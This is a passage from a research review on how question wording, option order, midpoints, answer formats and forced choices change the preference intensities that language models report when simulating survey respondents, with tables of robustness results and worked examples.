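| Phi-3.5-mini | 61% | 71% | 53% | 53% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 65% | 55% | 44% | 32% | 40% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 50% | 65% | 29% | 47% | 29% |
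| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 32% | 16% | 8% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16% | 23% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Within the Llama family, the largest model is far steadier than the others, but size isn't the only factor, since Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini do about as well as Gemini-1.5-Pro. For most models, paraphrasing a question changed answers more than replacing single words did. Rupprecht and colleagues describe the combined change as the worst for every model except Phi-3.5-mini, although by their own figures reversal alone was a little worse for Llama-3.1-8B and clearly worse for Qwen-2.5-7B. Gemini-1.5-Pro kept its answers on more than half of the questions after either change alone, but on only 24% after both together, so testing each change separately can overstate how steady a model is.

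The bottom rows of the table look worse than they are, because an exact match is a strict test for a model whose answers vary. If a model chose between two options at random with equal probability, two batches of 25 answers to the same question would have identical counts only about 11% of the time. On ten-point scales, four of the nine models (Gemini, Phi, Mistral and Yi) gave the same answer all 25 times to the original question, while the answers of the two smallest Llamas varied widely. A changed distribution therefore means that the answer changed for those four models, but for the two Llamas it may only reflect repeated sampling.

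Rupprecht and colleagues recommend shorter answer scales because most models reproduced their answers less often on longer ones. Part of that difference is arithmetic, since there are more ways to miss an exact match with ten options than with three. Short scales are also more stable partly because they record less about the intensity of a preference.

### The last option, the midpoint and "don't know"

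Rupprecht and colleagues found that all nine models favoured the last option in a list, as people sometimes do when an interviewer reads the options aloud. They had expected the models to favour options near the top, as people tend to do when they read a questionnaire themselves. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was last as when it was first. According to Kang's *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), a later version of the study covers 18 models and 334,800 interviews, and finds the same tendency in almost all the models.

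On an opinion scale, the last option is usually one of the extremes, so a tendency to choose it changes how strong the opinion appears. A simulated citizen would seem keener on a carbon tax if "strongly in favour" came last in the list than if it came first. The size of this shift probably varies across a persona's ratings, whereas a uniform shift would be harmless. A persona that already chooses the last option can't move any further, and one that wavers between two answers probably moves more easily than one that never wavers.

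Position seems to affect "don't know" answers as well. In the example of a reversed list that Rupprecht and colleagues print, "don't know" moves from last place to first. With reversed options, the share of refusals and invalid answers fell from 40% to 8% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 19% to 2% for Llama-3.1-8B, but rose from 15% to 28% for Llama-3.2-1B. On questions about elections, Qwen's share fell from 91% to 34%, so an apparent guardrail around a sensitive subject may be partly an effect of the order of the options. This complicates adding up intensities, because a citizen who doesn't answer has no intensity, and dropping that citizen will give a different total from counting them as indifferent.

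Removing the "don't know" option made little difference to the larger models. In people, it tends to push those without an opinion towards the middle of the scale, and Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed a weak tendency to do the same. The size of the effect varied widely. On ten-point scales, Llama-3.1-8B's average answer moved about 2.5 points closer to the centre, while Yi-1.5-6B's moved almost 3 points away from it.

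Adding a midpoint had a more consistent effect. When a scale went from four options to five, every model's average answer moved towards the centre, by between 0.16 and 0.53 points. On longer scales, the direction varied by model. When a scale went from ten options to eleven, the average answers of Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini and Mistral moved about 1.1 points towards the centre, while Phi-3.5-mini's moved 1.6 points away from it.

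Adding a midpoint can lower one persona's score without changing another's. Suppose the electrician strongly favours the carbon tax and the teacher somewhat favours it, and a researcher scores these answers as 2 and 1. If the researcher adds "neither for nor against", scored as 0, the electrician may well give the same answer while the teacher switches to the new option. The teacher, who scored half as high as the electrician with four options, would then appear to have no preference. This is a persona-by-format interaction, and experiments on models without persona prompts can't show how often it happens.

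### Why average scores can hold still

Some evidence suggests that the order of the options has little effect. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measures how often models agree with authoritarian views, using 15 questionnaires that psychologists developed for people. One statement, for example, calls for "law and order instead of more civil rights". Seventeen models rated their agreement with each statement, first with the options in the usual order and then in reverse. Their average scores in the two orders had a correlation of 0.93. When the models reasoned in free text and other models judged how far they agreed, the correlation was 0.73. On average, reversing the options raised scores by 0.03 in the first format and lowered them by 0.03 in the second. The 95% intervals (−0.06 to 0.13 and −0.15 to 0.06) allow for larger shifts, but the results show no sign of the dramatic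 effects that Rupprecht and colleagues report.

Both results can be right, because the benchmark's score averages many statements and ignores how strongly a model agrees. A model that moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" keeps the same score. Einwiller and colleagues therefore showed mostly that the direction of the models' answers is stable. The correlation also does not reflect changes that move all the models together, which was also true for Mazeika and colleagues' fitted utilities.

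Psychologists remove some of the bias from questionnaires by including statements with opposite meanings, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out. Suppose a questionnaire has five statements in praise of obedience and five against it, and a new format adds one point of agreement to every answer. The authoritarian score rises by a point on the first five statements and falls by a point on the others, so the average stays the same even though all ten answers have changed.

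*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) scored 56 models' answers to questionnaires on personality and attitudes to risk twice, once using only the items worded in one direction and once using only those worded in the other. Some models were nearly as stable as human respondents, but even leading ones such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 showed substantially different profiles between the two scorings. The measure of response bias averaged 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones. It was larger for questions about risk than for those about personality, possibly because models have seen more personality tests in training.

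Models' answers to well-known questionnaires may look unusually stable because the models are familiar with the items, which they would not be with a newly written policy question. When *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reworded items to make it less obvious what they measured, models became less consistent across items about the same value.

Even without deliberate balancing, shifts in random directions average out. If each of a hundred answers moves by one point, up or down at random, their average typically moves by only a tenth of a point. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) found that consistency still varies from question to question in larger and more consistent models. On some value-laden questions these models all gave the same answer every time, while on others their answers split.

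Averages over many questions are fine for comparing models, but a decision about a carbon tax may rest on a single question, with no opposite statement to cancel the bias and no other questions to dilute it. Adding more citizens also does not remove a lean they all share.

### Answers that flip and answers that slide

Changing the wording, order or labels in a survey can move a model's answer to the other side of the scale, for example from "somewhat in favour" to "somewhat against". It can also change only the intensity of the answer, for example from "strongly in favour" to "somewhat in favour".

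Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, came close to separating changes in which answer a model prefers from changes in how strongly it prefers it. They put 206 World Values Survey questions to models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and varied the prompt style, the order of the options and the labels, for example replacing letters with the digits 0 to 3. They measured how often the most likely answer changed (the mismatch rate) and how far the whole distribution moved (the Jensen-Shannon distance). In their example, a model gives two options probabilities of 10% and 90% in one version and 40% and 60% in another. The mismatch rate doesn't count this as a change because the most likely answer is the same, but the model looks much less decisive in the second version.

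With two options, the mismatch rate captures only changes in which option the model chooses, while the distance also captures changes in how strongly it favors that option. On longer scales, the mismatch rate also counts some changes in strength, such as a move from "very important" to "rather important". To isolate intensity, a researcher could set aside the answers that cross the midpoint and measure how many steps the rest have moved. This simple calculation would be useful for the experiments already done.

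The two measures can disagree. Shen and colleagues found that most of the base models, which only continue text, changed their most likely answer more often than the versions trained to follow instructions, even though the base models' distributions moved less. The base models' options were nearly tied, so a small shift was enough to change the most likely answer. Counting changed answers can therefore pick up tiny changes in weak preferences and miss large changes in intensity.

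Larger models were again steadier, but averaging over several prompt styles did not remove the effects of order and labels. Models that were sensitive to the style of the prompt were usually also sensitive to the options. The correlations for the mismatch rate ranged from 0.65 to 0.93, depending on how the researchers extracted the answer. For some models, a small change in extraction, reading the probability of the letter "A" with a space in front of it rather than without, changed the most likely answer on more than half of the questions.

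Kang's audit tests whether asking one question first changes the answer to a second. It uses 18 pairs of questions, many of them from old American polls, and one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Kang read the model's probabilities for each answer instead of sampling answers, and for 13 pairs also swapped which option was "A" and which was "B". On 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the probabilities were above 99% or below 1%. When the order or the letters mattered, the model often went from near-certainty about one answer to near-certainty about the other.

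Researchers often average over both assignments of letters, which can make a preference look moderate when it isn't. For one pair in the audit, the averaged probability of answering "yes" to both questions was 39% in one order and zero in the other. The 39% is the average of about 68% with one assignment of letters and 9% with the other. It looks like a mild lean towards "no", but neither assignment produced one. Averaging reduces the bias in the direction of the preference, but the remaining disagreement between versions can then be mistaken for a weak preference. The same can happen when researchers swap the options in forced choices, so they should report each version as well as the average.

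### What a persona prompt might change

Tjuatja and colleagues, Rupprecht and colleagues, and Einwiller and colleagues did not use simulated citizens in their perturbation experiments. Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that a persona might make answers more robust, and leave the question to future work. A persona could also make answers less robust, for instance if the model can predict only roughly what a retired teacher in Oregon thinks about taxes. In the terms of the variance test, these experiments estimate the format effect and the noise for a single respondent, but they can't estimate the persona effect or the interaction.

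Shen and colleagues had models answer each question as a person from each of six countries, including Mexico, Egypt and Germany, with three prompt styles and three versions of the options. This design could show whether, for example, the Egyptian persona's answers move more than the German persona's when the options change. But they used the personas to test whether naming a country brings the answers closer to that country's survey results, and they averaged over all nine formats, which removes the information needed to compare how much each persona's answers move.

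Kang also had the model answer eight question pairs as an average adult American in the year of the original poll. Its answers remained nearly certain on seven of them, but the effects of question order changed greatly. On one pair, swapping the questions shifted the two probabilities of a given answer by a total of 0.01 without the persona and 1.00 with it. On another pair, the persona reduced the total shift from 0.98 to 0.11. So a persona line can create an order effect or largely remove one. The test used one small model and one kind of persona, and it compared a persona with no persona rather than two citizen personas. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a format affects every persona equally. Researchers have also run paraphrase tests on personas themselves, which bear on this more directly.

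Einwiller and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction to promote authoritarian views, which is related to a persona prompt. The instruction moved most models from disagreement to agreement and made extreme answers more common, especially in Gemini 3. Such an instruction might reasonably produce stronger opinions. But a persona prompt that describes a citizen as a firm partisan could inflate the ratings even on questions where partisanship is irrelevant, as a blunt manner might.

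### How far people move

Question order can also change people's answers. In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked half of its respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then asked the same about Al Gore. The other half heard the questions in reverse order. As Kang recounts, 50% called Clinton honest when his name came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Gore led by 18 points in answers to the first question and by 3 points in answers to the second.

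On the corresponding pair in Kang's audit, moving a question from first place to second changed the model's probability of answering "yes" by 28 percentage points for one politician and 46 for the other. The model's order effects differ from those in human polls in pattern as well as size. In human polls, the share of people who answer the two questions differently is almost the same in both orders. It was 22.1% and 22.5% in the Gallup poll, and other researchers have found close agreement across 72 datasets. In the model, this share differed between the two orders by more than two percentage points on 13 of the 18 pairs.

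Question order matters less in personality tests, where earlier research found that it has little effect on people's scores. *CAPE* (2025) compared a random order, an order that groups questions by trait and one that rotates through the traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted significantly, mainly when questions were grouped by trait.

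*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) makes the most direct comparison, giving people and models the same altered prompts for classifying texts. Both were sensitive to a new set of labels or a new label format, but typing errors and a reversed list of labels affected people less. Classifying a text differs from stating a preference, so the result may not apply to the strength of preferences. It does suggest that researchers should treat changes to scale labels differently from changes to order. Replacing "strongly" with "very much" may also change real citizens' answers, and an accurate simulation would change with them. Accuracy is a weaker justification when a simulated citizen's support for a carbon tax depends on which option comes last, at least if the people it represents would read the list on paper.

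## Survey experiments that change the form of the answer

A researcher can also leave the question alone and change how the model has to answer it. Suppose the question is how the Ohio electrician feels about a carbon tax, with five options scored from −2 ("strongly against") to +2 ("strongly in favour"). For choices, the question is whether the electrician prefers the tax or present taxes. These are the usual ways of collecting the answer:

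| Form of answer | What the model returns | What counts as intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Single option | A digit or label, such as +1 | Distance from the midpoint |
| First-word probabilities | The probability of each option's label as the next word | Distance of the average score from the midpoint |
| Stated percentages | A percentage that the model writes for each option | Distance of the average score from the midpoint |
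| Free text | A sentence or two, which a second step converts into a score | Distance of that score from the midpoint |
| Forced choice | "A" or "B", many times over | How lopsided the choices are |
| Choice with a neutral option | "A", "B" or "neither", many times over | How lopsided the choices are, and how often the citizen takes a side |

Probabilities and percentages mix the strength of an opinion with the model's uncertainty about what the opinion is. Suppose the model is certain that the electrician is somewhat in favour of the tax, which scores +1. For the teacher, it gives 75% to "strongly in favour" (+2) and 25% to "strongly against" (−2). The teacher's average is also +1 (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2), so the two citizens appear to care equally, even though the model gives no probability to the teacher having a mild opinion. If the researcher takes the most probable option instead, the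 teacher scores +2. Averaging understates how much a citizen cares when the model can't predict which side the citizen is on, and it will do this to some personas more than others.

### Eight methods on the same questions

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of collecting an answer. They generated 32 million answers with ten open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt described a real survey respondent, and the model, in the role of a political scientist, had to predict that person's answer. Three of the four surveys covered voting in the 2016 American election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections. The fourth had seven questions about social and cultural change, each with five ordered options.

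Three of the methods read the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer, and one of these first supplies a fixed opening such as "My answer is". Another three restrict the model to a fixed format: a single option, reasoning followed by an option, or a percentage for every option. In the last two, the model answers freely and then converts its own text into an option or percentages.

Requiring the model to choose a single option gave the closest match to individual people's votes. On an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that gives each option equal weight, this method scored higher than first-word probabilities by 0.15 in the American election and by 0.24 and 0.22 in the German ones. The combination of method, model and option list made an even larger difference. In the German elections, scores differed by over 0.35 between combinations, even among those that did better than randomly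 shuffled human answers.

The five-point questions matter more here because a vote doesn't record intensity, and the method made much less difference on these questions. Requiring a single option improved accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.015, and letting the model reason first improved it by 0.05. Ahnert and colleagues also used the earth mover's distance to compare the model's answers with human answers for whole groups, such as women or the residents of one state. The distance was 0.070 with the baseline method, first-word probabilities. It was 0.016 smaller when the model stated percentages and 0.012 larger when it chose a single option. The method that best predicted how a person votes was therefore not the one that best reproduced how a group's answers spread along a scale.

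In the largest models, first-word probabilities were also the least consistent form of answer when the researchers reversed or relabelled the options. Agreement between a persona's answers was 0.27 for first-word probabilities, 0.60 for stated percentages and 0.74 for single options, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compared letting models choose any number from 0 to 100 with limiting them to steps of ten. The free choices were distributed more smoothly, while the answers in steps of ten bunched around a few values, but both averages were too low. In *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), models rated social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) while playing 7,530 survey participants. Putting all 16 questions in one prompt, instead of asking them separately, brought Llama-3.3-70B's distributions about 8% closer to the human ones but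 moved Gemma-3-4B's further away. A gap between two ratings may therefore depend on whether the model sees both questions at once.

### One set of probabilities, three sets of answers

In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested fourteen "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for every point on a scale instead of writing text. As personas, they used the profiles of 100 real people from a survey of Lithuanian employees.

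A researcher can turn a model's probabilities into a single answer in several ways. If a model assigns probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40% to the answers 1 to 5, the average is 3.9, which rounds to 4. The most probable answer is 5, and a random draw could give any answer from 1 to 5.

The rounded averages were much further from the human distribution than the probabilities themselves. Random draws restored the spread, but because each draw is independent, they weakened the correlations between a persona's answers to different questions. For seven of the fourteen models, the score for matching the human pattern of correlations fell by more than half. If a researcher measures intensity as the gap between two ratings, independent draws add noise to every gap.

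The personas made little difference. Differences between questions accounted for between 50% and 85% of the variance in the rounded answers, compared with about 20% in the answers of the same 100 people. When personas differ so little, even a small effect of the format on some of them could be larger than the differences in intensity researchers hope to measure.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is available both as a decision model and as an ordinary text generator. It leaned towards agreement by 1.48 human standard deviations as a decision model and by 0.53 as a text generator. The format may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts were partly in different languages and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not confirm that the underlying model was the same.

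### Free text compared with reference statements

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, avoid asking for a number. A simulated consumer looks at a product and writes briefly how likely they are to buy it. An embedding model then turns the answer into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same for five reference statements, which run from a purchase being very unlikely (1) to very likely (5). The method, semantic similarity rating, gives each rating a probability according to how close its statement is to the answer:

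> *p*(*r*) = [*γ*(*r*) − *γ*min] / sum over all five ratings of [*γ* − *γ*min]

Here *γ*(*r*) is the cosine similarity between the answer's vector and that of statement *r*, and *γ*min is the lowest of the five similarities. Without the subtraction, the distribution would be almost flat, because even opposite statements about buying something have similar vectors.

Suppose the five similarities are 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.46 and 0.44. Subtracting the lowest, 0.30, from each leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.16 and 0.14, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0%, 9%, 23%, 36% and 32%. These probabilities give an average rating of 3.9. Maier and colleagues repeat this with six sets of statements and average the results.

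This conversion tends to narrow the range of scores. Even an answer that repeats the top statement word for word won't score 5, because the neighbouring statements still receive some of the probability. If its similarities to the five statements are 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.80 and 1.00, it scores 4.3. The method has a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Maier and colleagues left it at 1, but halving it would raise the score in the first example from 3.9 to 4.1 for the same text.

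They tested the method on 57 surveys of personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. They compared it with asking for a digit directly and with having the same model read the text and then pick a digit. The correlation column shows the correlation between simulated and human average ratings across the 57 products, divided by the correlation between two halves of the human sample. Similarity is 1 when the simulated and human distributions are identical.

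| Model and form of answer | Average rating | Spread between products | Correlation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct digit | 2.96 | 0.11 | 82% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, follow-up rating | 3.67 | 0.55 | 85% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | 3.77 | 0.31 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct digit | 3.17 | 0.40 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, follow-up rating | 3.33 | 0.75 | 92% | 0.59 |
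| Gemini 2.0 Flash, semantic similarity | 3.51 | 0.42 | 91% | 0.80 |
| People | 4.0 | 0.1–0.2 | | |

When asked for a digit, the models usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5. GPT-4o's follow-up ratings were spread five times as widely across the products as its direct digits, but their correlation with people's ratings was almost the same. Much of that increase in spread comes from the scoring, since the follow-up and similarity ratings use the same texts but have spreads of 0.55 and 0.31. Gemini's spread less than doubled from the direct digits to the follow-up ratings, so a correction that works for one model may not work for another.

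One reason to be cautious about the good results is that Maier and colleagues work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products. They also tuned the reference statements by hand to these 57 surveys, so the statements may work less well elsewhere. Finally, a realistic distribution doesn't guarantee a high correlation. When the researchers removed the demographic descriptions, Gemini's distributions matched people's even better (0.91), but the correlation fell from 92% to 50% because the model now responded favorably to nearly everything.

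### Models that rate their own text

A model may be biased when it rates text it wrote itself. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested this with 345 short answers written by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The model wrote as five personas with different styles, such as blunt, hedging and informal, and each answer had a target rating from 1 to 5. Claude, GPT-4o and a version of semantic similarity rating then each rated the answers.

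| Rater | Average error | Variance of errors | Exactly on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.23 | 0.21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Semantic similarity | +0.08 | 0.87 | 50% |

Claude's ratings of its own text were only slightly more biased than GPT-4o's, so self-rating adds little bias. The errors of both models vary about a quarter as much as those of the similarity method. Vera Pichardo takes this as a sign that language models' ratings are artificially precise. A simpler explanation is that the models are better at the task, since they also hit the target more often. But one researcher set all the targets, so it is hard to tell how accurate any of the raters is.

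For intensity, where the errors fall on the scale matters more. Claude was nearly unbiased at the extremes, but it rated texts with a target of 2 about 0.66 points too low, so mild dissatisfaction was often rated as strong. Similarity rating placed extreme texts too close to the middle. In a pilot with 17 texts, replacing its formal reference statements, such as "I am very dissatisfied", with vivid descriptions of a bad experience raised its exact matches from 53% to 82%.

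### Choices with and without a neutral option

A forced choice makes respondents appear to have a preference even when they don't mind either way. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models, answering as themselves, to compare pairs of values such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

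The researchers then ranked each model's values by its remaining choices, and compared this ranking with one from forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Leaving out the neutral answers made the two rankings much more similar. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, which suggests that the remaining choices reflected stronger preferences. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they made few choices from which to rank their values.

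The harm from forcing an indifferent citizen to choose depends on how the model breaks the tie. If it picks at random, the choices split evenly and the fitted gap is correctly close to zero. The same happens if it always picks the first option and the researcher swaps the order. But if it picks the same policy ten times out of ten for some trivial reason, the fitted gap is large, and the indifferent citizen has as much influence as one who cares intensely.

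Forced comparisons can polarise models' answers in experiments on social bias. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models about women and men in scenarios where someone gains an advantage. Llama-3.1-70B answered yes about equally often for both when asked about each separately, but picked women 77 percentage points more often than men when it had to choose between them. Neither result measures the strength of a preference, because yes/no answers can't show one if the model answers yes for everyone, and a model with only a slight preference may choose the same side every time. Step-by-step reasoning made the forced choices both more biased and more stable across rewordings, so stability alone is poor evidence of a strong preference.

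Neutral answers are also hard to interpret. "Equal preference" means a gap of zero, while "depends" means that no single gap would be right, and a model may give either answer because it was trained to avoid taking sides. When Marcuzzi and colleagues offered a neutral option, the models made fewer choices, but the choices they made remained heavily skewed. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) warns that a middle category is not the same as an option to decline to answer.

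A neutral option does offer a way around one problem with forced choices, which is that they can't separate a citizen's preference gap from the noise in the answers. Suppose a citizen answers "neither" whenever the two randomly drawn utilities differ by less than a threshold *t*. With an average gap of *m* and noise of *s*,

> *P*(A) = Φ((*m* − *t*) / *s*)  and  *P*(B) = Φ((−*m* − *t*) / *s*)

The two shares give *m*/*s* and *t*/*s*, and dividing the first by the second gives *m*/*t*, the gap measured in thresholds, which doesn't depend on the noise. If the electrician chooses the carbon tax 50% of the time, present taxes 10% and "neither" 40%, both ratios are 0.64, so the gap is one threshold. If the noise halves, the shares become 50%, 0.5% and 49.5%, but the gap is still one threshold. In a forced choice, the same change in noise would have raised the carbon tax's share from 74% to 90%,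 as if the electrician cared more. However, each citizen's gap is measured in that citizen's own threshold. A blunt citizen may pick a side over a difference that would lead a polite one to answer "neither", so the ratios still can't be compared between people without a further assumption.

### Whether formats affect all personas equally

On this evidence, direct digits and averaged probabilities tend to compress the scale, while follow-up ratings by a model stretch it and forced choices polarise it. Earlier findings conflict, however. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study that found cultural leanings grow stronger without closed options, and another that found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent. Even strong compression would be harmless when adding up intensities if it affected every persona equally.

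Few studies test this. The closest is an exploratory analysis by Vera Pichardo, who checked whether the difference between Claude's ratings and similarity ratings depended on the persona. The average difference ranged from 0.20 points for the informal persona to 0.46 for the detailed one. The variation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19), but with only 69 texts per persona, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The analysis also looked at shifts in the ratings, and the gaps between a persona's ratings could widen without changing their average.

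Psychologists routinely test whether a questionnaire works the same way for different groups, a property called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes it as a necessary condition for comparing groups. The weaker form, metric invariance, requires a given increase in the underlying trait to raise answers by the same amount in every group. Scalar invariance also requires answers to start from the same point in every group. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested both forms on simulated men and women. Metric invariance held only partially, after allowing exceptions for some questions, and scalar invariance failed. The starting points differed from question to question, so subtracting one rating from another would not cancel them. The test used a single format, so the differences could be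 larger or smaller in another.

Ahnert and colleagues already have much of the data needed to test directly whether a change of method compresses, say, Republicans' answers more than Democrats'. For each of 500 described Americans, they have answers to the same seven five-point questions from all eight methods. They measured how far each group's answers were from the human ones, but reported each method's effect only as an average across groups, so the results would still need to be broken down by group.

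## Utilities fitted to forced choices

The best evidence for stable preference intensities comes from forced choices. A researcher asks a model thousands of times which of two outcomes it prefers, then fits utilities to the answers with a Thurstonian model. In the models tested so far, the pattern of these utilities hardly changes when the researcher rewrites the questions. But those models answered as themselves, so the tests could miss changes in a simulated citizen's intensities.

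### The case for stable intensities

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 23 models among 500 outcomes. The larger models chose more consistently. A consistent model that prefers a horse to a kayak and the kayak to $10 also prefers the horse to $10. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes broke this rule.

They then put the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, in several versions, and fitted new utilities to each version.

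| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Language | English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish |
| Syntax | Altered capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and typing errors |
| Framing | For example, asking which option the model would "select" instead of "prefer" |
| Option labels | A/B, C/D, X/Y, 1/2, One/Two, Red/Blue and Alpha/Beta |
| Context | The question alone, or the question after long records of software repairs |

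Within each set, they correlated the utilities from every pair of versions. The correlations were high for both models in all five tests, but not for randomly generated utilities. They also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes while revealing the software records in ten stages. GPT-4o-mini's utilities drifted only slightly, with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07.

Fitted utilities are steadier than single survey answers partly because they draw on many questions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which uses a similar method, makes 12,500 comparisons among 500 items. Each item appears in 50 comparisons on average, so one odd answer has little effect on its utility.

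Lotteries test intensity more directly. Suppose a model's fitted utilities are 0 for present taxes, 1 for a kayak and 2 for a carbon tax. If the gaps measure intensity, a coin toss between the carbon tax and present taxes should have a utility of about 1, the same as the kayak. If the model only ranks the outcomes, the coin toss could fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to such lotteries and compared them with the average utilities of the possible outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. This is good evidence that the relative sizes of a capable model's utility gaps reflect more than rank order, because its choices under risk roughly agree with them.

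### What the correlations leave open

Multiplying all the gaps between utilities by the same factor doesn't change a correlation, so a high correlation can hide a large change in the size of the gaps. In one of their checks, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities at several temperatures and found correlations above 0.99. A higher temperature pulls every choice towards 50–50, so it should shrink the gaps unless the fitting procedure rescales them, but the correlations don't show whether the gaps shrank.

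The list of outcomes also makes high correlations easier to achieve, because it ranges from an asteroid strike to a gift of $10. Suppose the utilities across the whole list have a standard deviation of 1, and a rewording moves each one at random by about 0.3. The correlation between the two versions would be 0.96. The same rewording would give a correlation of 0.71 among policies whose utilities have a standard deviation of only 0.3, and a simulated assembly deciding on taxes would be choosing among policies like these.

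Small changes matter even more when a researcher turns utilities into rates of exchange. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such figures, they fit a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives of each nationality:

> utility = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

If two nationalities have the same *a*, the rate of exchange between them is *e* raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. Stretching all the utilities by the same factor doesn't change this rate, because it multiplies *a* and *b* alike. But if *a* is 0.2, a rewording that moves one *b* by only 0.14, on a scale from about −3 to 3, doubles or halves the rate.

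Held-out accuracy, the other common measure of coherence, is the share of new comparisons in which the model chooses the outcome with the higher fitted utility. It doesn't measure strength of preference, since doubling or halving the gap between two outcomes' utilities leaves it unchanged.

Studies that compare the numbers themselves find larger changes. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to eight models in English and one other language. Between languages, the probability of choosing a given option changed by about 0.20 on average, and each model switched its preferred option on two to six dilemmas. The models' answers were generally more extreme in English, although the relationships among the results held. A researcher who simulated some citizens in English and others in Spanish might therefore find that the English speakers seem to have stronger preferences.

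A choice model can fit a language model's answers well in every format and still give different parameters in each. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fitted such a model to choices between options with different average payoffs and risks. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, one fitted parameter was 0.31 with the standard prompt, 0.33 with a compact table of the options, and 0.19 with neutral sentences describing them. The fit explained 89% to 92% of the variation in all three formats. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the same parameter was 0.63, 0.51 and 0.60. Compared with the standard prompt, the sentences lowered the parameter by 40% in the smaller model but only 5% in the larger one. A similar difference between two personas would be a persona-by-format interaction.

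### Order effects as a sign of indifference

When two outcomes are close in value, even a capable model sometimes picks the same letter regardless of which outcome that letter represents. GPT-4o tends to answer "A" in such cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to express indifference this way when a prompt allows only two answers.

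In their example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money, with the options presented in both orders. It takes the car in both orders if the sum is $1,000, and the money in both orders if the sum is $10,000. At $3,000, where it might plausibly have no strong preference, it answers "A" in both orders, so its choice depends on which option is labelled A. Averaging the two orders makes the $3,000 case a 50–50 choice. For a wide range of models, utilities fitted to averaged choices predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging.

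The same results would appear if the model had a preference in the middle case but a constant pull towards "A" overrode it. Suppose GPT-4o would choose the car over $3,000 about 73% of the time if the letters had no effect. A strong pull towards "A" could raise this to 99.8% when the car is option A and lower it to 1.8% when the car is option B. The average is 50.8%, which looks like indifference. At $10,000 the preference for money would be strong enough to overcome the pull. The better fit is consistent with both explanations, because averaging also removes much of a constant pull.

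The model's probabilities could distinguish indifference from a preference hidden by the effect of option order. In the example, the order adds 5 to the log-odds of the car in one case and subtracts 5 in the other, so averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages recovers the 73%. A researcher could raise the sum from $1,000 to $10,000 in small steps and average the log-odds of the two orders at each step. The average should stay near zero over any range of sums where the model is indifferent, but change steadily if the order effect is hiding a preference. Sampling ten answers in each order won't show this, because the model will nearly always choose the car all ten times in one order and the money all ten times in the other.

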